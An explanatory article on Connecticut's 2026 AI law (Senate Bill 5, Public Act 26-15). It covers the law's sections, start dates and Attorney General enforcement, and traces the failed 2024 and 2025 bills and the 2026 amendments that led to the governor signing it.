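# Connecticut's Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act (Senate Bill 5 of 2026)

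## What the law is, who enforces it and when its parts begin

The Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act (CART Act) is a state law on artificial intelligence and children's online safety. The legislature passed it as Senate Bill 5 in spring 2026, and Governor Ned Lamont approved it on May 27 as Public Act 26-15. It has 39 sections and is 74 pages long. Some sections regulate the companies behind companion chatbots, image generators, hiring software and social media feeds, and the few companies that train the largest AI models. Many others assign work to the state, such as setting up an online AI academy, studying how AI affects jobs and listing the AI systems that state agencies use.

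The Act is an omnibus that combines separate laws under one number. The law firm Davis Polk wrote in *Connecticut enacts sweeping AI legislation addressing multiple AI applications and use cases* (2026) that the legislature had combined what most states would probably have passed as six bills, amid talk in Washington of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The Act has nothing like the "high-risk" category in the European Union's AI Act, which applies a common set of obligations to listed uses. The law firm Kilpatrick, in *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation*, also describes the Act as a set of rules for particular uses rather than a broad governance framework.

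A business therefore has to check its products against the Act one part at a time. A company that sells a companion chatbot and also screens its own job applicants with software falls under two sets of definitions, with two starting dates and two enforcement clauses. The meaning of "artificial intelligence" also varies. Several sections define it broadly as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as content, predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. Section 37, on the state's own systems, retains an older and quite different definition. The employment rules don't use the term and instead cover any technology that "uses computation" in the relevant way.

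### The names

The name "Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act" does not appear in any of the law's 39 sections. The enacted text is titled only *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), as was the committee bill. The name "CART Act" comes from the bill's sponsors. Representative Hubert Delany and Senator James Maroney, who chair the legislature's AI caucus, used it on May 1, 2026 in the Connecticut House Democrats' *AI Caucus Applauds Senate and House Passage of C.A.R.T. Act* (2026). The Connecticut House Democrats' fact sheet, *SB 5*, gives the name in full.

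Attorney General William Tong's office adopted the name "CART Act" in September, in its *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026), and practising lawyers use it too. The Connecticut Governor's Office emphasized online safety for young people when it announced the law in *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026). Senate Bill 5, Public Act 26-15, the CART Act and the online safety act are all the same law.

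### The parts and their dates

The Act defines an AI companion as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. A long list of exclusions covers customer service bots, chatbots inside video games and voice-controlled speakers, among others, if they meet certain conditions. The operator is the person or business that provides or runs the companion for users.

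In the workplace, the Act regulates "automated employment-related decision technology" (employment decision tools), which is software that processes personal data and whose output is a substantial factor in a decision such as hiring, promotion or dismissal. The developer makes or substantially modifies the tool, and the deployer, usually the employer, uses it.

A frontier developer is a firm that trains, or sets out to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the last calendar year. Provenance data, stored in a file or its metadata, record where the content came from and how it has been changed. A WARN notice is the advance written notice of a plant closing or mass layoff that the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act requires larger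 employers to give. An independent verification organization is a private body with state approval to check whether AI models meet stated safety standards.

On June 2, 2026, six days after approving Public Act 26-15, the governor signed House Bill 5222, a long consumer protection bill that became Public Act 26-100. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026), the bill repeals sections 1 and 33 of Public Act 26-15 on passage and replaces them with similar provisions. Neither section had taken effect by then, so the versions in Public Act 26-15 never will.

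Section 1 would have required any business that sold consumers an AI product by subscription to provide a notice of terms. Its replacement applies only to businesses that make a generative AI system with more than one million monthly users and sell subscriptions to it. Section 33 set up a pilot program for independent verification, due to run from July 1, 2027 to June 30, 2030. The new version runs from October 1, 2027 to March 31, 2031.

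With those changes, the timetable is as follows.

| Begins | Sections | Subject | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| On passage (May 27, 2026) | 16, 28, 29, 32, 35 | Workforce study, economic planning, technical advice to legislators and the Attorney General | State bodies and the University of Connecticut |
| July 1, 2026 | 17, 18, 23–25, 27, 31, 34 | Connecticut AI Academy, working group on further legislation, AI in schools and teacher training | State and educational bodies |
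| October 1, 2026 | 2 | Whistleblower protection; internal reporting channel by January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers; the channel, large ones only |
| October 1, 2026 | 13, 14 | Use of an employment decision tool is no defense to a discrimination complaint | Employers |
| October 1, 2026 | 15 | Provenance data in AI-made images, audio and video | Makers of public generative AI systems with over one million monthly users |
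| October 1, 2026 | 1, now section 46 of Public Act 26-100 | Notice of terms to AI subscribers | Makers of such systems that sell subscriptions to consumers |
| October 1, 2026 | 26 | Disclosure of whether layoffs relate to AI or other technological change | Employers that file WARN notices |
| October 1, 2026 | 30, 37, 38 | Inventory of and standards for the state's own AI; publicity for the academy | State agencies |
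| January 1, 2027 | 4–6 | Safety rules for AI companions, with further rules for minors | Operators |
| January 1, 2027 | 19–22 | Publicity for the academy | State agencies |
| July 1, 2027 | 3, 36 | Plan for a "sandbox" (product tests under relaxed rules); state data for use in AI | State agencies |
| October 1, 2027 | 7–12 (formally in effect since October 1, 2026) | Notices about employment decision tools | Developers and deployers |
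| October 1, 2027 | 33, now section 47 of Public Act 26-100 | Pilot program for independent verification | Department of Consumer Protection and participating organizations |
| January 1, 2028 | 39 | Personalized feeds, warning labels and default settings for minors | Social media and similar platforms |

Public accounts of the law have tended to give one start date for all its parts. Lockhart (2026), in the news site CT Mirror, used the headline *New CT AI, data privacy laws go into effect Oct. 1*. The Connecticut Attorney General's announcement listed protections for children who use chatbots and written notice from employers among the rights consumers would enjoy "beginning October 1, 2026". Under the enacted text, the chatbot rules start on January 1, 2027, and the employer notices on October 1, 2027. The announcement also mentioned discrimination by means of AI, for which the October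 2026 date was correct. *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, and *SB 5 in Five*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, both correctly give January 1, 2027 for AI companions.

Only 15 of the 39 sections have an effective date of October 1, 2026, and one of them, section 1, no longer existed by then. Six others are the employment sections. Their definitions and duties took effect on that date, but the duties apply only to tools that an employer deploys on or after October 1, 2027. As of early December 2026, several of the best-known parts of the Act had not yet begun to apply.

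### Enforcement through the consumer protection law

Connecticut did not create a new AI regulator. Most of the Act's duties on business are enforced through the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA), the state's general consumer protection law, which dates from 1973. CUTPA's central provision, section 42-110b(a) of the general statutes, prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in trade or commerce. CUTPA applied to AI before 2026. Mondaq's *Old Laws, New Tricks*, an account of an earlier advisory from the Attorney General, gives the example of a business that uses an AI system to advertise a product and misrepresents its price or quality.

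In an ordinary case, someone has to prove that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. The Act removes this step by treating any breach of its rules as an unfair or deceptive practice, which lawyers call a per se violation. For example, if an operator offers a companion in 2027 without posting on its website the suicide and self-harm protocol that section 5 requires, the Attorney General can establish a violation by showing that the protocol was not posted, without showing that the omission misled anyone.

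According to Mondaq, CUTPA lets the state demand documents and records, compel testimony and enter business premises during an investigation. The Attorney General can then ask a court to order the business to stop the violation. Covington's *Connecticut Extends AI Regulation to Subscriptions* (2026) puts the civil penalty for willful violations at up to $5,000 each, but the Act doesn't say how to count violations. If a product fails to give 10,000 users a required notice, the maximum penalty is $50 million if a court counts one violation per user, or $5,000 if it counts the faulty product as a single violation.

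Some sections are not enforced through CUTPA. Under Section 2, on frontier developers, the Attorney General can collect a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation and seek an injunction, both in the Superior Court at Hartford. The developer cannot have the injunction suspended during an appeal. Sections 13 and 14 are part of employment discrimination law, under which workers can bring complaints themselves. Section 26, on layoffs, has no penalty clause.

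### Who may sue

CUTPA can normally be enforced by private people as well as by the state. Section 42-110g gives a private right of action, meaning a right to sue under the law, to any person who suffers "any ascertainable loss of money or property" from an unfair or deceptive practice. The Connecticut law firm Wiggin and Dana, in *2026 Legislative Session* (2026), calls the section one of the most powerful tools available to the state's consumers. Courts may award punitive damages, costs and attorneys' fees, and one plaintiff may sue on behalf of a whole class. The legislature had mostly widened this right over the years. In 1979 it dropped the requirement that the plaintiff have dealt directly with the defendant, and in 1995 it added a right to a jury.

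For most of the Act, the legislature ruled out private suits under section 42-110g of CUTPA. A job applicant who never gets the required notice can complain to the Attorney General, but cannot sue the employer under CUTPA, alone or in a class action. The word "solely" in the enforcement clauses also excludes the Department of Consumer Protection, which ordinarily shares the enforcement of CUTPA. The clauses do not bar an ordinary negligence suit by someone whom an AI system has injured. The rules for the verification pilot let a company show a jury its verification in private cases over personal injury or property damage, which presupposes that such suits will happen.

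Connecticut first used this model in its 2022 data privacy law. By Wiggin and Dana's count, the 2026 session raised the number of such provisions from four to twelve, almost all of them about technology, though the twelve include section 1 of the Act, which House Bill 5222 had already repealed. The firm therefore advises technology companies that their main risk is a single public office, so good relations with it matter more than money set aside for private lawsuits. Relying on one office also means that enforcement will depend heavily on how much time and staff it can spare. For the employment rules, the Act provides for a cure period, which is time to correct a violation before the state may sue.

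The legislature did not use the same wording everywhere, however.

| Sections of the Act | Attorney General alone enforces | Section 42-110g does not apply | No private right of action, in so many words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (repealed), 5, 12, 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 (minors and AI companions) | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| 39 (social media) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Section 6, which covers minors' use of companions, has caused the most confusion. As enacted, it contains no private right to sue and no time limit for suing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), writing before the governor signed the Act, told clients at the top of its summary that the Act allows private suits over minors' use of companions, but further down that the Attorney General has exclusive authority over the same rules. IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI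 Sex Chatbots for Minors* reported that parents could sue within three years of a violation. Both accounts may rest on earlier drafts. Davis Wright Tremaine also describes a duty to explain adverse employment decisions that is not in the final text.

Section 6 is better read as barring private suits, though no court has confirmed this because the section starts only in January 2027. Under its wording, it "shall be enforced solely by the Attorney General", and allowing private suits would make "solely" meaningless. The argument for private suits is that the legislature wrote three limits into section 5 and only one into section 6, and courts often presume that a difference in wording is deliberate. If section 42-110g still applies, a parent with a financial loss could try to use it. Wiggin and Dana, however, list section 6 among the provisions that only the Attorney General enforces, and describe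 the three-part wording elsewhere as "belt-and-suspenders", a redundancy meant to foreclose doubt. The Future of Privacy Forum also finds no private right in the companion rules.

Section 39 differs in substance as well as wording. It makes a violation an unfair or deceptive trade practice but adds no enforcement terms of its own, so CUTPA's usual ones apply. Wiggin and Dana accordingly identify it as the only one of the Act's CUTPA provisions that the Attorney General does not enforce alone. From 2028, users or their parents could therefore sue a social media platform themselves, including as a class. The obstacle is section 42-110g, which requires a loss of money or property. Most social media is free, and a plaintiff complaining of lost sleep or anxiety would still have to point to such a loss.

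## 2023 to 2025: the earlier Connecticut bills and why they failed

Connecticut's first law on artificial intelligence, Public Act 23-16 of 2023, covered the state's own use of AI and placed almost no duties on private companies. It grew partly out of a 2022 study by the Connecticut Council on Freedom of Information and a clinic at Yale Law School. According to Route Fifty's *Governor Paves the Way for an 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2023), the researchers found that state agencies had begun using automated systems for decisions that affect residents' lives without telling the public whether the tools had been developed properly and fairly.

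*An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence, Automated Decision-Making and Personal Data Privacy* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2023) requires the Department of Administrative Services to publish a yearly list of the AI systems that state agencies use. The list gives each system's name, vendor and function, whether it makes or informs decisions, and whether the agency assessed its impact beforehand. Since February 1, 2024, agencies have had to assess whether an AI system would cause unlawful discrimination or an unlawful disparate impact before introducing it. A disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. If the head of the agency concludes that the system would have either effect, the agency cannot use it. The courts must follow the same steps for their own systems. The legislature revisited these rules in the CART Act in 2026.

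Public Act 23-16 affected businesses in two ways. It required new state contracts to bind contractors to the state's data privacy law, and it required a working group to advise the legislature by February 1, 2024 on matters that included regulating AI in the private sector. The chairs of the legislature's General Law Committee helped lead the group. One of them, Senator James Maroney, a Democrat from Milford, became the main sponsor of the 2024 and 2025 AI bills. Both bills were numbered Senate Bill 2 and titled *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence*, so press reports about them are easy to misdate. The Senate passed the 2024 bill by 24 votes to 12 and the 2025 bill by 32 to 4.

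### Senate Bill 2 of 2024

The 2024 bill would have made companies responsible for the risk of discrimination in AI systems they sold or used. The committee version, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), defined the bill's central term, "algorithmic discrimination", as any condition in which an AI system "materially increases the risk of any unjustified differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of age, race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic. A company could therefore fail to meet the bill's requirements before its system had harmed anyone, and the treatment had to be unjustified but not necessarily illegal under other laws. The definition excluded a company's tests for bias in its own system and efforts to increase diversity by widening a pool of applicants.

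The main duties applied to "high-risk" systems, which make or strongly influence a "consequential decision" about someone, such as whether to offer a job, a loan, housing, insurance or medical care. In the committee version, the system had to be a "controlling factor" in the decision. The Senate lowered this to a "substantial factor", according to the Connecticut Business & Industry Association's *Senate Approves Sweeping AI Legislation* (2024).

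The committee version would have required developers and deployers of these systems to use "reasonable care" from July 1, 2025 to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Reasonable care is the standard in ordinary negligence law, roughly what a careful company would do in the same position. That standard alone gives companies little guidance, so the bill added specific steps, assigning some to developers and others to deployers.

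Suppose a software vendor sells an employer a program that ranks job applicants. The vendor, as the developer, would have had to tell the employer the program's purpose, the type of data used to train it, how the vendor had tested it, and its known limits, including any risk of discrimination. The employer, as the deployer, would have needed a risk management program that was reasonable in light of a recognized framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It would also have had to tell applicants about the software and check every year that it was not discriminating. If the employer found that the software had probably discriminated, it would have had 90 days to notify the state.

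The employer would also have had to complete an impact assessment, a written record of the program's purpose, the data it processed, the results it produced and how well it performed. The assessment would have had to analyze any foreseeable risk of discrimination and describe what the employer had done to eliminate it. If the program was substantially modified, a new assessment would have been due within 90 days. The state could have demanded the assessment during an investigation, but the public could not have obtained it through a freedom of information request.

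If the state sued a company that had carried out these steps, the court would have presumed that the company had used reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise. This rebuttable presumption would have made a vague duty manageable, because a company could follow the steps and expect to be fairly safe. It also meant that the state would have judged care largely by paperwork.

The bill would not have let private individuals sue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Setting the Stage* describes the Attorney General as the only enforcer, though the state's human rights commission would have kept its existing powers over discrimination. Until June 30, 2026, companies would have had 60 days to correct a violation.

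The Senate added rights for people who received an adverse decision. They could learn the main reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The Senate also exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from many duties, provided they did not train the system on their own data. CBIA pointed out that the bill never defined "training". A small firm that bought off-the-shelf hiring software would presumably have to fine-tune it with its own data, and might lose the exemption by doing so. The criticism was fair, since the gap affected the small firms the Senate was trying to spare.

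### The veto threat of 2024

The Senate passed the bill on April 24, 2024, with every Republican opposed. CT Mirror reported that Microsoft and IBM favored the bill and that Google had moved from opposed to neutral, while the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group with more than 1,000 member companies, opposed it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also urged the House not to take it up.

The bigger obstacle was Governor Lamont, a Democrat like Maroney. House Speaker Matt Ritter had warned Maroney the week before that he was unlikely to call a vote unless Maroney addressed the administration's concerns about the first seven sections, which contained the rules for businesses. Maroney narrowed those sections, but not enough to satisfy Lamont. "We're stuck between him and the governor," Ritter said. After the Senate vote, Ritter indicated that he might call the bill anyway unless the administration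 said openly that Lamont would veto it.

Lamont then did so. *Connecticut swings big on AI regulation—and strikes out* (Lazzaro, 2024) quotes him as unconvinced that "you want 50 states each doing their own thing", or that Connecticut should go first. He wanted the governors to act together if the federal government would not lead. He worried that burdensome rules would lead all the AI startups to set up in Georgia or Texas instead of Connecticut. He also thought the bill was moving too fast, after two weeks of intense rewriting. He supported a smaller bill that would have criminalized deepfake pornography and deceptive AI media close to an election.

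Ritter did not call a vote, and the bill lapsed when the session ended on May 8, 2024. Colorado passed a similar law that month but has since replaced it. Maroney told Pluribus News that he would return with a "better bill" and a "bigger coalition" (*Connecticut AI regulation bill crumbles amid Gov's veto threat*).

### Senate Bill 2 of 2025

The second bill kept the duty of reasonable care when it left committee, but Maroney and the committee had weakened many of the related provisions. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 2* (2025), algorithmic discrimination now meant a use of AI that results in "unlawful" differential treatment or impact, so the bill no longer covered treatment that other laws allowed. Companies had to report discrimination to the Attorney General only if it affected at least 1,000 consumers. A system's output did not count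 as a substantial factor if a person meaningfully considered the data and had the authority to change the result.

The committee version also included a third role, the integrator, defined as a company that builds someone else's high-risk system into its own product. Integrators and developers would have had to agree by contract on who would supply the required documents. The duties would have begun on October 1, 2026.

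These changes did not win over Lamont, who said on May 14, 2025 that he was still very cautious about the bill. Maroney spent much of that day rewriting it. He reached a deal with Senate Republicans at about 9:30 p.m., and the Senate passed the new version shortly before midnight, according to Government Technology's *Connecticut State Senate Passes State AI Regulations Bill*. The amendment removed the requirements for reasonable care and impact assessments, along with the rules for general-purpose models, leaving businesses with mostly disclosure requirements.

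| | 2024, as the Senate passed it | 2025, as it left committee | 2025, as the Senate passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | Yes | No |
| Impact assessments | Yes | Yes | No |
| Notice that AI is a substantial factor in a decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons for an adverse decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appeal | Any adverse decision | Only if it rests on wrong data | Only if it rests on wrong data |
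| Main exemption for deployers | Under 50 employees and no training on own data | Developer takes over the duties by contract | Health care entities under federal privacy rules; federal contractors |

The amendment also shortened the list of consequential decisions. The Office of Legislative Research's analysis of the amended bill no longer lists insurance, or health care outside government services. But the amendment did not restore the 2024 exemption for small firms, and CBIA complained in *Senate Amends AI Bill, But Concerns Remain* (2025) that businesses of every size would have to make the disclosures.

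Some of the bill's supporters were unhappy too. Senator Gary Winfield of New Haven, who had worked on the issue with Maroney, voted for the amended bill but said it had a "glaring hole", according to News 12 Connecticut's *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them*. He thought it no longer protected Black and brown residents from biased systems, and Maroney apologized to him.

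Government Technology, citing nonpartisan legislative staff, reported that the bill would cost $3 million or more in the budget year starting July 1, 2025. That figure is probably for the committee version. The Connecticut Office of Fiscal Analysis' *OFA Fiscal Note* (2025) on that version estimated costs of at least $1.4 million for the economic development department and $485,000 for the Attorney General. Those two costs and three of the other items totaled about $2.9 million. In its *OFA Fiscal Note* (2025) on the amended bill, the office lowered the two estimates to at most $1 million and $225,000, but it still expected the Attorney General to need up to three more employees.

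The House never voted on this bill either. The morning after the Senate vote, Lamont was more open to the bill and said he would read it, but he repeated that he did not want Connecticut to be the first state in its region with rules that could scare away innovators. Hartford Business Journal's *What are the new AI laws in Connecticut?* reports that he again threatened a veto. Ritter let the session end on June 4 without calling the bill for a vote.

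Ritter's position had hardened since 2024. He now said he tended to agree with the governor and that the state was too small to go first. "Connecticut is a small state of 3.5 million people," he said in remarks that the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2025) reproduced later that June. Maroney's concessions had gained him eight more Senate votes than the year before, but not the support of Ritter or the governor, either of whom could stop the bill.

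### The arguments over the two bills

Lamont's main legal argument was that Connecticut already had strong consumer protection laws and would hold people accountable for anything illegal. Discrimination in hiring, lending and housing was already illegal, whether a person or a program made the decision.

The supporters' best reply was that people may not know enough to complain of discrimination by software. A rejected applicant who does not know that software ranked her, or what data it used, has little reason to suspect discrimination, and an employer that bought the software from a vendor may know hardly more. The impact assessments and vendor documents in the 2024 bill would have put this information in writing before anyone complained. The Yale study had found similar secrecy in state government. Senator Saud Anwar, a physician, argued in 2024 that the harm was already happening, since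 insurers were using algorithms to deny medical claims within a second. In 2025, Maroney cited recent studies on discrimination against people with "Black-sounding" names.

Lamont's answer doesn't address this point, because a strong law does little against conduct that nobody can detect. The 2025 amendment partly addressed it. Applicants would have known that software had influenced a decision and the main reasons for it, but no one would have had to test the software for bias across all applicants. An applicant who receives accurate reasons for her own rejection still can't tell whether the system rejects women, for example, more often than men.

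The opponents' best argument was that Connecticut is a small state. A Connecticut employer would have had costs that a competitor in a neighboring state did not, and a company that sold software nationally could have faced different rules in each state. Lazzaro, who considered technology executives' warnings about innovation mostly self-interested, agreed that state-by-state rules would be a burden and cited the patchwork of state privacy laws as a precedent. In 2024 business groups proposed that the rules take effect only once enough surrounding states had adopted similar ones, but the bill did not include that condition.

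The prediction that AI startups would leave is less convincing. The 2024 bill defined a developer as anyone "doing business in this state" who built a covered system. A Texas company that sold hiring software to Connecticut employers would have had the same duties as a company in Hartford, so a startup that moved would have escaped them only by giving up its Connecticut customers. The Consumer Technology Association complained that the obligations would reach far beyond the state. Lamont made a better version of the argument in 2025. He feared that 30 other states would lure away Connecticut's programmers by using the headline that it was a leader in regulating AI. Neither bill became law, so Connecticut's experience cannot show whether he was right.

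Lamont's preference for federal rules also looked less realistic by 2025. Martin Looney, the president of the state Senate, said he would accept waiting for national regulation if there were any real chance of it. That May, the U.S. House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws (MultiState, *Connecticut's AI Bill Sheds Major Mandates*, 2025). The U.S. Senate had rejected the ban by July 1.

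### What passed in 2025, and what the sponsors changed

Connecticut did pass some AI measures in 2025. Legislators made deepfake revenge porn a crime and funded AI education, according to CT Mirror. Maroney also added some housing-related protections to that year's update of the state's data privacy law, as Pluribus News reported in *Connecticut legislators pass sweeping AI bill*. Senate Bill 1484, which was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination against employees, failed along with Senate Bill 2.

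For 2026 the sponsors dropped the general duty of care. Maroney focused on AI in employment, companion chatbots and protection for whistleblowers, and no longer tried to regulate decisions about loans, housing or health care. He worked with Lamont's office on the text. The sponsors also added material from two bills the governor backed, one on a regulatory sandbox and one on young people's use of social media and chatbots (PPC Land, 2026). They brought back the AI Academy and the disclosure in layoff notices from the 2025 bill.

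The sponsors moved closer to Lamont's view that existing law should address discrimination. The CART Act's only new rule on discrimination is that using an automated tool is no defense to a complaint, and the act creates no new duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

The duty to give reasons for an adverse decision lasted longer than the duty of care. It was in both bills the Senate passed in 2024 and 2025, and the sponsors included it again in a 2026 draft, but only for employment. According to Maroney, it was removed at the request of the governor's office.

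## February to May 2026: how Senate Bill 5 was written, amended and passed

Senate Bill 5 went through five versions between late February and April 21, 2026. The General Law Committee, which Senator Maroney chaired with Representative Roland Lemar, wrote the first two. Maroney then filed three amendments, each of which replaced the entire bill, and the Senate adopted the last one. These revisions added Governor Lamont's social media proposals and removed several clauses that would have let private individuals enforce the bill.

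### The committee's versions

The General Assembly's text of the first version (drafting number LCO 1886) is 97 pages long. This version would have created an Artificial Intelligence Policy Office in the economic development department to run a "Learning Laboratory". A company with an AI product would have paid $5,000 to apply, and the office would have had 30 days to accept or reject the application. Accepted companies would have shared information with the state, which would have used it to judge whether its laws on AI were working.

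After a public hearing on March 4, the committee voted 21 to 0 on March 16 for a substitute, which reached the Senate on April 2 as File 338. The substitute dropped the office and the laboratory. Instead, the economic development department would plan a regulatory sandbox and recommend any necessary legislation by January 1, 2028. According to the Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026), Senate Bill 86, which Lamont backed, had an identical provision. The substitute therefore added the first of the governor's proposals to the bill more than a month before the Senate voted.

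File 338 also contained a "safe harbor program", which would have done more for businesses than the sandbox plan. A business that used AI could have drafted guidelines for itself and others and asked the Department of Consumer Protection to approve them. The department would have invited public comment and decided within 180 days. The program, which a third party could have run, would have had to include an independent review of every member at least once a year and discipline for members that broke the guidelines. Members that followed the guidelines would have counted as complying with both CUTPA and the state's data privacy law. A member accused of a violation would have had at least ten days to correct the problem.

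The program would have given companies certainty but weakened CUTPA, whose wording is general so that it can cover practices nobody has thought of yet. A company could have followed its approved guidelines, misled customers in a way the guidelines did not cover, and still counted as compliant. Under the committee bill, the Attorney General and the Insurance Commissioner would also have accepted applications. The substitute left that job to the Department of Consumer Protection, which had already told the committee that the governor's budget did not cover its new duties. The program is not in the final Act.

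The committee also tried to protect state employees. Under File 338, the state could not have used AI to modify or impair a union contract in force. That ruled out using AI to cut wages, benefits or regular hours, or to take over employees' duties. Michelle Gilman, the Commissioner of Administrative Services, warned that such restrictions could delay efforts to modernize state services. Maroney's first amendment replaced them with a ban on any use of AI in state government that reduced the number of state employees or their pay. The ban does not appear in the fiscal note on the second amendment, and no section of the final Act is devoted to it.

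Private individuals would have had more power to enforce the law under File 338 than they have under the Act. If an operator broke the rules on minors and AI companions, the young user or a parent could have sued within three years for actual and punitive damages. A worker could have complained to the state's human rights commission if an employer gave no advance notice of an employment decision tool. The rule on AI subscriptions was an ordinary CUTPA provision, and File 338 did not reserve enforcement of that rule to the Attorney General.

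The clause on minors is probably the source of later reports that parents may sue over AI companions within three years. Legislators removed this explicit right to sue, which also strengthens the view that only the Attorney General can enforce section 6 of the Act.

### The three amendments

The amendments are numbered LCO 4063, 4261 and 4418. The table compares them with the committee's versions and is based mainly on the amendments' fiscal notes. The costs are sums of the agencies' estimates for the fiscal year that began on July 1, 2026.

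| | LCO 1886 | File 338 | LCO 4063 | LCO 4261 | LCO 4418 (adopted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of text or fiscal note | February 25 | April 2 | April 14 | April 21 | April 21 |
| Safe harbor program | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | No |
| Limits on AI that affects state workers | Union contracts | Union contracts | Jobs and pay | Not listed | No |
| Discrimination through an employment tool | Discriminatory practice | Discriminatory practice | Discriminatory practice | Tool is no defense | Tool is no defense |
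| Pilot for independent verification | No | No | Under the Attorney General | Under Consumer Protection | Under Consumer Protection |
| Social media rules for minors | No | No | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Cost in the first year | No estimate | $4.3 million | $1.6 to $3.9 million | At least $2.2 million | $1.7 to $2.0 million |

The second amendment made the largest additions. According to the Connecticut Office of Fiscal Analysis, it added the rules for social media platforms and new requirements for the state's own AI systems. It also rewrote the provision on workplace discrimination. Under File 338, an employer would have committed a discriminatory practice by using a tool in a way that had the effect of causing discrimination. The amendment replaced this with the rule now in the Act, which bars an employer from citing its use of the tool as a defense.

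Employers gained another concession between File 338 and the final text. File 338 would have required them to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision, including how much the tool's output had contributed to it. If the tool had used personal data from someone other than the worker, the worker could have examined and corrected the data. Maroney said the governor's office had asked to remove the duty to give reasons.

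Andrew Freedman is the chief executive of Fathom, which promotes using state-licensed private organizations to check AI systems. At the March hearing, he asked the committee to include such organizations in the bill, and the bill's first amendment did so through the pilot program for independent verification.

### The projected cost

Later versions of the bill left out an Office of Health Strategy program that accounted for almost half the projected cost of File 338. The office would have spent $1.5 million a year removing identifying details from patients' records and releasing the data to researchers, and $500,000 on a yearly competition on uses of AI in health care. The Connecticut Hospital Association and the hospital system Middlesex Health had objected that it was unclear whether the data sharing complied with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law.

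The table in the Connecticut Office of Fiscal Analysis's note on the bill as passed lists costs totaling between $1.7 million and $2.0 million in the first year and about $1.5 million in the second. The second-year figure is probably too low. According to the note's text, the Department of Administrative Services will need $200,000 every year for computer systems and bias assessments, but the table includes that money only in the first year. Adding it would bring the second-year total to about $1.7 million.

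The largest item is the Attorney General's office, which the fiscal analysts expected to need seven more employees: three assistant attorneys general, two information technology analysts, a program manager and a paralegal. Their salaries would cost $483,556 for nine months of the first year and $628,075 in the second year. The analysts used the same figures for File 338 and all three amendments, although the office's duties changed from one version to the next, so the estimate is rough. A fiscal note does not provide money, so the office could add these employees only if the state paid for them.

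### Why Lamont changed his position

Lamont had threatened to veto Maroney's bills in 2024 and 2025. By the day of the House vote in 2026, his spokesperson, Cathryn Vaulman, was saying he looked forward to signing Senate Bill 5. CT Mirror (2026) attributed the change to a deal between the two men that added parts of Lamont's proposals to the bill.

Lamont had backed two relevant bills that session. Senate Bill 86 contained the sandbox, now section 3 of the Act, and rules for companion chatbots similar to those in sections 4 to 6. House Bill 5037, filed at his request, covered minors' use of social media and became the basis for section 39. The General Law Committee's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026) on House Bill 5037 describes it as substantially similar to a 2025 bill that had passed the House with strong bipartisan support. Lamont and Attorney General Tong were therefore trying to pass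 these rules for a second time. By the time Maroney added its subject to Senate Bill 5, House Bill 5037 had been on the House calendar since March 26.

Combining Lamont's proposals with Maroney's gave Lamont a reason to sign the bill, since a veto would have killed his own proposals too. It also removed the obstacle in the House, where Speaker Ritter had refused to call votes on the earlier bills because Lamont objected to them.

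The bill was also easier for Lamont to accept because it had no general duty of care and so required less of businesses than the earlier ones. When the Senate passed it, Vaulman praised the "helpful clarity" it offered in "specific use cases", CT Mirror reported. But Lamont had threatened a veto in 2025 even after Maroney made concessions, so the governor's own proposals probably made the difference in 2026. Vaulman's statements do not explain why Lamont no longer objected to Connecticut acting ahead of other states while the Trump administration was still urging states to leave AI to the federal government.

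### Business and technology groups

The state's main business association, CBIA, liked the training programs but opposed most of the rules. Its vice president, Chris Davis, told the General Law Committee that state law already protected employees and that the employment provisions were unnecessary, according to the committee's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026) on Senate Bill 5. On this view, employers already barred from discriminating would also have to pay for notices and paperwork, which would be hardest for small employers. CBIA asked for narrower definitions, more time and exemptions for small businesses. The Connecticut Restaurant and Hospitality Association supported its argument with examples of how the rules could affect a small restaurant.

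On February 25, a week before the hearing, Attorney General Tong issued a memorandum warning businesses that existing civil rights, privacy and consumer protection laws applied to decisions made with AI (Bordonaro, 2026, *AG Tong issues legal guidance on how Connecticut laws apply to AI*). This unintentionally helped the opponents, because the Connecticut Bankers Association cited the memorandum when it questioned whether the employment rules were needed.

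Tong nevertheless supported the bill. He had appeared with Maroney at a press conference on February 5 and quickly endorsed many of the bill's ideas. After the House vote, his office said that neither state nor federal law had kept pace with AI. The two positions are compatible, because a ban on discrimination does not necessarily require an employer to tell applicants that it uses software. Rock Vitale, whose company helps businesses adopt AI, argued at the hearing that people should know when AI is part of a decision that affects their livelihood.

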